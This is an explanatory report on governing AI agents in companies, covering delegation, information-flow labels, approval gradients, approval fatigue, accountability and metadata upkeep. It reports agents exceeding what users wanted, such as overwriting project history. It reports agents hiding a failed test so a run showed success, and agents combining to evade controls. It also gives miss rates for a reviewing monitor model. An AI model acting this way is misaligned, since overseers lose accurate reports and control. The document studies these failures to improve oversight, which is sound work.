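Delegation can also multiply a budget. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands over work gives up part of its own allowance, so the same money can't be spent twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over minus $100 and end up with $100 more than it started with. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that the ledger needs testing as much as the agent does.

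### Agents that influence one another

A company might try to solve the supplier problem by dividing the work. One agent reads customer records and writes case notes in a shared folder, and another reads the notes and emails suppliers. Neither agent has both permissions, but the customer's address can still reach the supplier through the notes.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to find such routes before anyone deploys the agents. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the arrows between agents whose actions are far enough apart in the company's structure.

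To measure this distance, Parisel places the company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams. If the smallest unit that contains both resources is D levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by up to 2 for sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, an action in finance and one in engineering are about 0.22 apart, while finance and legal, which share only the top of the tree, are about 0.88 apart. (Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", a different meaning from Bakal's.)

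An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything that can be done by agents it can reach along the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- no agent's effective autonomy covers actions that are too far apart
- the company has approved every arrow
- no agents can jointly get round a control, for example by combining data from areas that the company wants to keep separate

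The method would flag the two support agents if the company listed customer data and supplier communications as separate areas and the agents' arrow was above the threshold. It can also catch subtler cases. In one of Parisel's examples, one agent supplies the evidence for a release decision that another agent makes. The first agent can't approve anything, but it can influence the approval.

The method treats every possible influence as if it gave full control, so it will flag many harmless arrangements. It also doesn't represent time or sequences of actions. Ten refunds from the same account have a distance of zero, as do reading a record and deleting it. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and has not tested it on a real one. For now, the method is therefore better suited to choosing which arrangements to review than to blocking them automatically.

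### How a summary loses its label

Even a company that labels its data carefully can lose the labels when an agent writes something new. A customer record may have a "confidential" label in the database, but the language model receives and produces only text, so its summary has no label unless other software adds one. Once the agent saves it in a shared folder, the summary looks like any other note. Searching for the record's original wording may not find it, because agents often paraphrase, as they did in Ma and colleagues' test.

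Information-flow control addresses this by working out the label of each output from the labels of its inputs. In *SPA* (2026), a summary is at least as confidential as its most sensitive source and no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version in which the label is the set of people who may read a document. The readers of a summary are those who may read all of its sources:

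```
customer record      {support, finance}
supplier contract    {finance, procurement, supplier}
summary of both      {finance}
```

The supplier isn't in the last set, so the software blocks the email. The support employee who asked for the summary isn't in it either. Excluding the employee may be correct, but it will be annoying.

A decision can reveal information too. If an agent emails the supplier only when a customer has complained, the email reveals the complaint even if the text doesn't mention it. SPA therefore applies the complaint's label to any step that depends on the complaint.

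The label also has to stay attached to the content in every transfer between systems. Wei and Xiong note that neither MCP nor A2A has a built-in field for it. They list four fields that messages would need: the label, a fingerprint of the rules that apply, the version of the authorisation, and a sequence number to detect repeated messages. If a message arrives without them, the receiving system should assume the strictest label the content could have acquired. Someone also needs the authority to lower a label, for instance after removing the name and address from a question about an order.

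Strict labels soon interfere with ordinary work. Any word in the model's context might affect its output, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that for now the output must carry the labels of everything the model read. After the support agent reads one customer record, even the question "When will order 4471 arrive?" counts as confidential. Researchers call this "label creep". Kaptein and colleagues' data policy has the same weakness, because it scores what the agent has read rather than what the email contains.

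Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce label creep by hiding the data from the model that plans the work. The planner handles the customer record as a named variable without seeing its contents, and a separate model with no tools reads the record and writes the summary. The summary keeps its label, but the planner can still send an unrelated email.

Dividing the work among agents can also limit the spread of sensitive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks, without real language models, and counted the tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly. In a 20-call task with five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central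 agent than with an ideal layout.

Labels also spread less when there were more agents, or when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But if every agent can communicate with every other, going from five agents to 20 increases the links to monitor from 10 to 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no layout can prevent label creep entirely, so some way of lowering labels is still needed.

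Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the label creep in an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That reduction is useful for routine business email, but a miss can leave a confidential summary without its label.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks whether information from a given source reaches a given destination. On a benchmark for this task, it found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The figures for FIDES were 54.0% and 50.5%, though the two systems did about equally well on existing security benchmarks. The flows NeuroTaint missed mostly involved information that had been reworded or carried from one session to another, as happens when an agent saves a summary for later.

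### Delay and blocked work

The checks seem fast, although there are few measurements. Kaptein and colleagues expect path policies to take little time compared with the language model, because the program only has to update a few values after each step, such as the highest sensitivity so far. Wei and Xiong have not measured their design, but they cite a test in which a related system took about 0.22 milliseconds to check delegated credentials for each transfer between agents.

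Waiting for human review takes much longer. The example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sends every order, payment and deletion to a reviewer, whatever its value, because these actions are irreversible. This would have stopped the ten refunds, but it would also delay a $5 refund.

*APEX* (2026) tested agents that pay for online services and found that a policy with a daily limit reduced total spending by 27.3%, or $150, while only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The researchers note that the policy was meant to block requests that exceeded the budget, but neither figure shows how many of the blocked requests a company would have wanted to pay for. A company with a daily refund limit could measure this for its own limit by counting how many refunds above it a person later approves. If nearly all are approved, the limit is probably too low.

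## When must a person approve, and who is accountable?

Bakal's governance gradient matches the amount of human control to the risk, unlike a rule that sends every refund to a reviewer, whether it is for $5 or $5,000. The gradient ranges from an agent acting alone to a person having to approve the action at one or more stages. In between, an agent might have to notify someone without waiting for an answer, or might be allowed to act alone only during business hours.

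### Placing three actions on the gradient

Bakal places a skill on the scale according to what it may change, the environment, the sensitivity of the data, the service's tier and how earlier runs went. The table applies most of these factors to three actions. It also shows whether someone can undo each action, because Bakal puts irreversible changes to live systems at the human end of the scale.

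| | Formatting code | Releasing to a test environment | Releasing the payments service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may change | The layout of some files | A test copy of one service | The service that customers use |
| Data | None | Invented test data | Customers' payment details |
| Service tier | Makes no difference | Tier 1, but no customers use this copy | Tier 1 |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, in seconds | Yes | The release, but not the payments that failed |
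| Reasonable position | The agent acts alone | The agent acts alone and tells the team | A person approves first |

The middle column applies only if the test environment is separate from the live one. If the test copy sends real emails or uses the live card network, a faulty release could affect customers, so the action belongs much closer to the human-approval end of the scale.

Some companies already sort their AI projects in a similar way. In *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, Markovic (2026) describes a decision tree at the bank Bradesco. The tree classifies projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

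### Can validators replace the approver?

In Bakal's scheme, a skill can run with less human oversight as its validator coverage improves. Coverage is the share of the skill's governance requirements that scripts can check. With full coverage, the agent can work alone. With partial coverage, scripts check what they can and a person judges the rest. With no validators, a person oversees everything.

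This rule conflicts with the rest of the scheme. A formatting skill without validators would need full human oversight, although Bakal gives code formatting as an example of work an agent can do alone. The payments release could go ahead without a person once someone had written a script for each of its rules. It would make more sense to set a minimum level of human control according to the possible harm, and never let validators lower that minimum.

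Coverage also depends on which requirements people write down. Suppose the release skill has five requirements, each with a validator, so its coverage is 100%. The payments team then adds a sixth that only a person can judge, such as whether the change looks too large for a minor version. Coverage falls to 83%, although the skill is now safer. Bakal wants governance teams to aim for higher coverage, but that target gives them a reason to leave out requirements that need human judgment.

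Yahoo gave more autonomy to skills that create cloud resources if the linked security skill had full validator coverage. Validator coverage seems a good basis for autonomy here, because a script can read many security settings, such as whether a storage folder is public. It is harder to write a script that decides whether to release payments-api while the refunds team is dealing with an unrelated emergency.

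### What a clean record shows

The other way for a skill to gain autonomy is to build up a record of runs without incidents. Bakal compares this to a new engineer who starts with supervised tasks and gradually gains independence. Markovic describes an AWS report, drawing on interviews with 154 executives, that gives similar advice: "Treat it like probation for a new hire." AWS also advises companies to keep the option of reducing an agent's autonomy, whereas Bakal describes only increases.

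A company should keep separate records of an agent's performance on different kinds of release, and continue to require approval for the rare ones. Suppose the release agent has completed 200 releases of payments-api without an incident. If all releases were alike, this would be good evidence that fewer than about 1.5% of them fail. But perhaps one release in 100 changes the structure of the payments database, which is much riskier. The record then contains only about two such releases, and an agent that failed half the time would still have a one in four chance of completing both without an incident.

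The record also depends on the approver. If the on-call engineer refused six bad releases during this period, the record looks clean because those releases never had the chance to cause an incident. Once the company stops requiring approval, the next bad release will go ahead. Refusals and corrections should count against the agent even if no customer noticed anything. A new model or a rewritten skill also makes the old record less relevant.

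A long clean record can also weaken the human check. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), quoted in Computer Weekly, warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

### Blocking, deferred and conditional approval

Bakal describes three patterns for approval. The agent can stop and wait (blocking), work on something else until the answer comes (deferred), or ask only if the risk passes some threshold (conditional). A company can combine the conditional pattern with either of the others, since the threshold determines only whether the agent asks, not what it does while it waits. In the payments release, the agent asks for approval if the tier is 1 or missing, then stops until it gets an answer.

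Deferral saves time, but a late answer causes problems. Suppose the agent asks for approval at 14:05 and the on-call engineer replies at 15:50, too late to fit the release in before the change window closes at 16:00. If the agent waits until the next morning, someone may already have released version 2.3.2, and the agent would replace it with an older version. An approval therefore needs an expiry time, and the agent has to repeat its checks before acting on the approval.

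The threshold for manual approval can also depend on how the agent behaves. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to requesting manual approval, and it stops if nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

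Parkinson and colleagues propose a more gradual threshold. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and a budget for borrowing more, and more powerful permissions use up more of the budget. For example, permission to read might have a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The amount used also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is 1.5 times the basic amount for an agent with one of these three, and three times for an agent with two. An agent with two can't get the third, however much of its budget is left.

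When the budget runs out, the agent sends its owner one request that covers everything it still needs. This could replace many small interruptions with one decision that deserves some thought. The design is still a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues say its effectiveness is an open question.

None of these patterns helps much if the agent asks for approval only after the harm has happened. Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is only one step a governance system can use, and that the system must also determine when to ask, what to show the reviewer and what a "yes" allows. Someone could also lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless. A reviewer who sees only the last step, such as an email to an approved supplier, has no reason to refuse.

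### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

Neither figure measures how carefully users review prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, and if only one in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. A user who approved 93% at random would stop only 7% of the dangerous ones. To tell these users apart, we need to know how often they refuse requests that should be refused.

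Anthropic paid for an experiment that tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

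Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in a stream of routine prompts, but weaker evidence about the payments release. The testers had no stake in the systems they worked on, while the on-call engineer would have to deal with a broken payments service. The engineer may also see only two or three requests a day. Anthropic sells the product that did better, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

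Auto mode also did worse on a more realistic test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewing model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

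Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. This is a simple way to increase human approval with the stakes, with manual approval starting when the work affects other teams.

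Too many requests can also lead people to avoid the approval system. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Slow approvals have a similar effect. According to Markovic, some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment must wait a month for an answer.

### What the approver needs to see

Anthropic's experiment didn't compare different prompts, so it can't show whether a better one would have helped. The closest evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users more to judge than a single command does. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't show that they are better at noticing danger in plans.

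Still, one request for the whole payments release is probably better than nine requests for its nine steps. It should include the facts that might change the approver's mind, as in this invented example:

```
Release payments-api 2.3.1 to production?

asked by       an engineer on the payments team
main change    how the service retries failed payments
may affect     checkout, refunds
checks         tests passed; old version available
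error limit    5% (raised from 1% last month)
not checked    whether refunds can handle the new retries
approval ends  today at 15:45
```

The "not checked" line is the most useful because it shows the engineer which part no validator covers. A message that reads "All checks passed. Approve?" encourages the engineer to approve quickly.

A company can also measure its approvers' attention as Anthropic did. It could occasionally insert a fake release request that should be refused, and count how many of these approvers accept. If they accept nearly all of them, the approval step adds delay but little safety.

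### Who answers for a failed release?

Suppose the on-call engineer gets the shorter message and approves version 2.3.1. A month earlier, the developer platform team, which maintains the release skill, had raised the error limit from 1% to 5% because brief bursts of harmless errors had stopped two good releases. During the ten-minute trial, 3% of payments fail. This is within the new limit, so the agent sends all traffic to the new version. The health check passes because the service is running. An hour later, customer support notices the complaints.

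Everyone involved has a reasonable defence:

| Who | Their defence | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who asked | It was a routine request | Asking for the right version at a sensible time |
| The team that runs the agent | The agent followed every step | Any step that the agent skips or gets wrong |
| The platform team, which maintains the skill | A colleague reviewed the new limit | Faults in the procedure, including the limit |
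| The on-call engineer who approved | The message reported that all checks had passed | The decision, given what the message showed |
| The payments team, which owns the service | Nobody asked the team about the limit | The service as a whole, and who may change its limits |

The last column shows one way to divide accountability. A company could choose another, but it has to choose before something fails. Here, the platform team is accountable for the 5% limit, and the payments team for having let another team change a limit that protects its service. In future, such a change should require the payments team's consent.

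Being accountable for the service is also different from being at fault. Customers and managers need one team to restore payments and explain what happened, even if someone else made the mistake. That should be the payments team, because it has authority over the service. A single "owner" field can't represent these differences, and it is even less useful if the name in it is out of date.

Official guidance supports naming people in advance. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and one of its four parts is making people "meaningfully accountable", according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. Organisations do this by defining checkpoints that require a person's approval. The framework also covers outside parties such as model developers, according to the law firm CMS's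 summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. CMS adds that human involvement should increase with task complexity. Possible harm would be a better guide, because even a simple task, such as deleting a customer database, can do serious harm.

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The announcement from CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, lists "accountability gaps" among the risks, along with agents gaining more privileges than they should have.

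### What the audit record must contain

Bakal's runtime records the agent's identity, the skill, the inputs, the actions and the outcomes. For the failed release, this would show that the agent followed its instructions. It might not show who raised the limit or what the approver saw, and the dispute depends on both. A fuller record would contain:

| What to record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The requester's identity and exact message | Whether the engineer asked for this version in production |
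| The agent's identity, the team that runs it and the model version | Who answers for the agent, and whether its model had changed |
| The skill's version, and who made and approved its last change | Who raised the limit to 5% |
| The service's owner at the time | Whether the request went to the right team |
| The approval request as it appeared, with the answer, the approver's name and the time | Whether the on-call engineer could have known about the limit |
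| Every tool call, with its inputs and result | Whether the agent skipped a step |
| Each measurement beside its limit | That errors stood at 3% when the agent went ahead |
| Each decision by the enforcement point, with the policy version | Whether the company's rules allowed the release |
| Who noticed the failure, when, and what they did | How long customers had trouble paying |

The text of the approval request is easy to overlook. If the log contains only "approved by the on-call engineer, 14:12", the engineer appears to have accepted the 5% limit, even though the request didn't include it.

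The agent must not be able to edit this record. Parkinson and colleagues' design uses an append-only log, where software can add entries but cannot change old ones. Auto mode's default rules also require the reviewing model to block attempts to turn off logging. The log needs its own access limits because full inputs and results may include customers' payment details.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

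The EU AI Act places legal duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, if the system is high-risk. Examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. An agent that releases payments software probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants is.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page contains the text of the deployer's main duties. The right-hand column applies them to the recruitment agent.

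| Duty | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | The company doesn't use a tool designed for ranking applicants to decide whom to dismiss |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | A trained recruiter can overrule the ranking and has time to read the applications |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk | Someone checks whether it unfairly rejects older applicants, and can turn it off |
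| Report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first | The company knows whom to contact, and who will do it |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where the company controls them | The supplier's default settings don't delete them after 30 days |
| Tell the people affected | Applicants know that the company uses AI to assess them |

Article 26 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it lets companies decide how to organise staff for oversight. But a company would meet the duty poorly if its recruiter accepted every ranking without reading the applications. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisation chart isn't enough evidence of oversight. A company should be able to show who reviews the system, what they may decide, what prompts them to step in, where they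 refer problems, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them from August 2026, the start date many older articles give. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

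A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The AI literacy duty already applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand the AI systems they work with. The duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the payments company if the Act applies to it. Training for on-call engineers could include what the release agent checks, what it can't check, and when to refuse a release.

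The six-month rule for logs is only a minimum, and it covers what the AI system generates automatically. If a recruiter overrules a ranking by email, the system's logs may not include that message. An applicant might also complain after seven months. A company that wants to explain its decisions should therefore store approvals with the logs and keep both for as long as people can challenge a decision, within the limits of data protection law.

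## Who keeps the metadata correct?

The release agent asks for approval from whoever the metadata names, so even a complete audit record is little help if the name is wrong. Fields go wrong in four main ways, with different effects on the agent:

| What went wrong | Example in the payments release | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A field is out of date | The skill's test command points to a folder that has moved | Runs no tests, and may report that they passed |
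| Two artefacts disagree | The skill requires the on-call engineer's approval, and a policy page requires the release manager's | Picks one, perhaps without mentioning the other |
| The owner has left | The contact for failed releases resigned in March | Reports a failure to a closed mailbox |
| An attacker has changed a field | Someone has replaced the approver with an accomplice | Gets approval from the wrong person and goes ahead |

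When an owner leaves, the record is harder to fix than an ordinary outdated field, because the owner was the person who would have corrected it. If that person was the approver, the agent waits for an answer it won't get, which only delays the release. A missing contact for failures is worse, because nobody learns that payments have stopped. Naming a team or an on-call rota instead of a person helps, but teams disband too, so software should compare the owner fields with the staff directory whenever someone leaves.

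### What agents do with outdated instructions

Many projects have outdated references in their context files, but only a small share of all references are outdated. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the context files of 356 repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, it flagged at least one reference to code that no longer existed, but it flagged only 1.27% of the 18,048 references it could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references and found that 32 were actually outdated.

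In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in context files. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. Developers corrected 61% of the mentions that went out of date, mostly in the same set of changes that moved the code. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less accurate. Of the 184 rules they checked, the code already broke 33 (18%) on the day someone wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

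None of these figures concern owners or approvals, but governance rules may have the same problem. A team might write "the on-call engineer approves every release" because it would like that to be true. A program that looks for changes since the team wrote the rule would find nothing wrong.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured how an outdated line in an instruction file affects an agent's work. They took three such lines from active projects and had two Claude models fix small bugs with the line left alone, corrected or removed, in 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests and returned an error, but the agents had shortened its output in a way that hid the error, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its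 first check of the repaired code tested nothing.

The agents usually found the right folder within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a count of completed tasks would not reveal the problem. They used an outdated path in 133 runs but mentioned the mismatch in their final message in only 21 of them. No agent corrected the file, though nobody had asked them to.

Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs when one of the lines was deleted. An outdated location for a piece of code had no effect, because none of the tasks needed that code. A company with limited time should therefore start with the fields that every release uses, such as the test command, the owner and the approver.

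### When two sources disagree

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu also recorded whether agents noticed conflicts between the instruction file and the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in most of its choices. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in a quarter of its 80 runs, and this broke the project's original tests 17 times.

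Xu and Wu attribute this to the file reaching the model as an instruction and the code as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool results so that text hidden in a web page can't redirect them. If a context file names the payments team as a service's owner and the catalogue correctly names billing, the agent may likewise prefer the context file, even after checking the catalogue.

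One sentence giving the code precedence reversed the result in most choices. A company could write a similar sentence for its catalogue, but it should apply only to descriptions. Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions, which an agent can check against the code, from rules, which it should follow. The owning team's name is a description, while an approval requirement is a rule. An agent that finds ten recent releases without approval shouldn't conclude that approval is unnecessary.

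### Maintenance at Yahoo

Yahoo's engineers mostly liked the company's skills, but Bakal reports that some were using month-old copies. Engineers installed the plugin once and updated it by hand when they noticed an announcement. The maintainers merged 68 sets of changes in the first 57 days. At that rate, a month-old copy would lack about 36 sets, perhaps including a revised security rule. The plugin didn't compare its version with the latest one, and Bakal's team couldn't measure how many engineers had old copies.

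Several business units had also published their own skills on overlapping subjects, and agents sometimes chose a skill from the wrong collection. In one case, an engineer asked about a build system, and the agent chose a general skill instead of the one for that team's system. The general skill may have been accurate, so checking each skill for errors wouldn't have prevented this. Combining the constraints of all the loaded skills wouldn't have helped either, because the agent never loaded the right one.

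Bakal calls this a gap in the framework itself. The design assumes one collection of skills, one map of how they connect and one set of rules for when to load them. It has no rule for choosing between collections, settling conflicts or deciding which collection is authoritative on a subject. A company could follow the design exactly and still have this problem, which would probably get worse as more teams published skills.

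People who noticed mistakes also had trouble correcting them. Engineers outside the maintaining team needed repository access, code-review permissions and other system rights before they could propose a change. Most contributions came from the maintaining team. Users could report a faulty skill through the assistant, and filed 26 reports of gaps or errors. The team closed all of them, though Bakal doesn't say how many led to a corrected skill.

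### Comparing the remedies

Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. For example, an agent could stop relying on an owner field after 90 days until someone confirms it. Reminders to confirm the field would also reveal many departed owners, because they wouldn't answer. But age may be a poor guide to accuracy. In a sample of 367 context files, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) found that files left without updates through more code changes did not have more broken references.

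A single expiry period wouldn't suit every skill. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), frequent updates occur mainly in a small group of complex skills closely tied to particular projects. A 90-day limit could be too long for those skills and unnecessarily short for the rest.

A version check at the start of each session would help with Yahoo's problem with old copies without requiring human judgement, but it can't detect errors in the latest version. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a related check, in which a script looks for recent code changes that lack matching changes to the documentation, then warns the agent. At least twice in that project, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

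A reference check can run whenever someone changes a file, as Treude and Baltes recommend. It is good at finding references to things that no longer exist, but it can't detect whether a reference is still correct. If the billing team takes over payments-api and the metadata still lists "payments-team" as the owner, the check passes because payments-team is still a real team.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more sensitive method, which stores a hash, a short code computed from a document's contents, with the material based on that document. When the document changes, its new hash no longer matches the stored one, and someone can check whether the material needs an update. The same work describes a file with 35 review rules whose heading still gave the number as 29, because the file had no check that could detect the discrepancy.

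A company can settle disagreements in advance by naming an authority for each domain. The staff directory could determine who belongs to a team, the catalogue could determine who owns a service, and the payments team's policy could determine who approves that team's releases. The company could also name one collection of skills as authoritative on each subject, which would supply the rule that Bakal's framework lacks. Xu and Wu's sentence about precedence is the closest thing to a test of this idea, but it covered only coding conventions.

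In the longer term, Bakal proposes that the people who use the skills share the work of maintaining them. Any engineer could propose a correction, trusted reviewers would approve it, and the platform team would maintain the overall structure. Users could catch a skill that runs without errors but no longer matches how they work, which a validator would miss. The developers in Ghimire and Damian's study corrected most outdated mentions of files, usually as they moved the code, which is mildly encouraging.

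But Bakal acknowledges that the model is untested, and the users of a skill have a stake in some of its metadata fields. An engineer tired of waiting for approval has a reason to propose removing the approval rule, so such changes should still need the service owner's consent.

Agents could do some of this maintenance, but they weren't reliable in a recent test. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (August 2026) gave six leading models a set of skills for one version of a software project and the official changes that produced the next version. The models had to revise the outdated lines in the skills and leave the rest alone. Across 105 releases, their average scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7% on a measure that combines the share of outdated lines they changed with the share of their changes that were necessary. They missed some affected files and rewrote some lines that were still correct. A person should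 therefore review any changes an agent makes to permissions or approval rules.

| Remedy | Most useful against | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Departed owners and forgotten fields | Not directly, but age didn't predict broken references in one sample |
| Version check at session start | Old copies | No test at Yahoo, which hadn't built one |
| Reference check when files change | References to deleted things | Detection, with 64% of inspected warnings correct |
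| Named authority for each domain | Conflicting sources | A precedence rule for coding conventions |
| Shared maintenance | Skills that no longer match practice | Not yet, though Yahoo tried parts of it |

### Proposals that a person can dispute

Someone still has to fill in missing fields and settle disputes, and few people in a company know enough to do so. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a system in which agents do much of this work but can't save anything until a steward, a person responsible for a set of records, has reviewed it. The steward can dispute each of the agents' reasons as well as their answer.

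Suppose the catalogue lists no owner for payments-api. One agent argues for the billing team and cites the reorganisation announcement. Another argues for the payments team and cites an old list of code reviewers. The steward can accept, reject or edit these arguments, or add another, and the system recalculates the scores after each change. When the review ends, the system saves the highest-scoring answer with the sources, the steward's changes and the rejected arguments. An engineer who later wonders why billing owns the service can see what the steward checked.

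Each argument starts with a base score from 0 to 1. Arguments on the same side strengthen one another, and arguments on opposite sides weaken one another:

```
new strength = sig(base score + 0.3 × support − 0.3 × attack)
where sig(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

example
  base score   0.70
  support      0.65 + 0.80 = 1.45
  attack       0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50
  new strength = sig(0.70 + 0.435 − 0.450) = sig(0.685) = 0.665
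```

The system repeats this calculation until the strengths settle. An answer's final score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of the arguments against it.

Akhtar and Freeman demonstrate the design on a temperature sensor called AHU-1-DISCH-T in an invented building. The name suggests that the sensor measures discharge air, but according to the manual it sits in a chamber where air streams mix. With the wrong label, monitoring software could mistake normal mixing for a failed heating coil. Before the review, "discharge air" scored 0.045 and "mixed air" scored 0.044. The score for "mixed air" rose to 0.821 after the steward rejected an objection to it that relied only on the abbreviation. Adding an argument from the manual raised that score to 1.758.

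The example shows that a steward can correct the agents' reasoning and leave a useful record of the correction. It covers only one sensor, so it isn't evidence that the method makes metadata more accurate. The scoring is also questionable because agents choose the base scores for their own arguments, and a document can count twice if two arguments draw on it. Akhtar and Freeman haven't measured accuracy or the steward's workload.

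Several safeguards are still only proposals, including a history that nobody can overwrite and a check before agents can use an earlier decision as a precedent. Without that check, agents could use one wrong ownership assignment as evidence for many more.

### Withdrawing authority when the evidence changes

Correcting a record doesn't automatically stop an action that someone authorised based on the old version. Suppose the company lets its release agent handle minor versions without approval because it has completed 200 releases without an incident, and then replaces the agent's model. The record of 200 releases is still accurate, but it describes the previous model's work.

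Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore asks whether evidence is still valid and also whether it applies to current conditions. Evidence must pass both tests to support a claim about the agent. The company's policy then determines how much authority the supported claims justify, up to a ceiling set by the principal. For the release agent, this might look as follows:

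```
ceiling      release minor versions without approval

old model
  evidence   200 clean releases with this model
  claim      the agent handles minor releases reliably
  authority  release minor versions without approval
  epoch      41

new model
  evidence   200 clean releases, but with the old model
  claim      no longer supported
  authority  release only with approval
  epoch      42
```

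The epoch is a counter that goes up by one whenever the agent's authority shrinks or grows. Each authorised action carries the epoch in which the agent received permission for it. If a release from epoch 41 is still in a queue when epoch 42 begins, the enforcement point rejects it and the agent has to ask again. The check works even though nobody has edited the company's policy. If the new model builds up a good record, the agent can regain its authority, up to the ceiling.

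Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, and rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests covered only trading and left out a harder case, in which authority changes between the last check and the action. Preventing this requires the check and the action to happen as a single operation, as with reservations in the refund ledger.

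The method depends on a person or system detecting the change. If the company replaces the model without updating the agent's record, the epoch stays at 41 and the agent keeps its old authority. Even after withdrawing the agent's permission to release, the company should usually still let it roll back.

### Tampered skills

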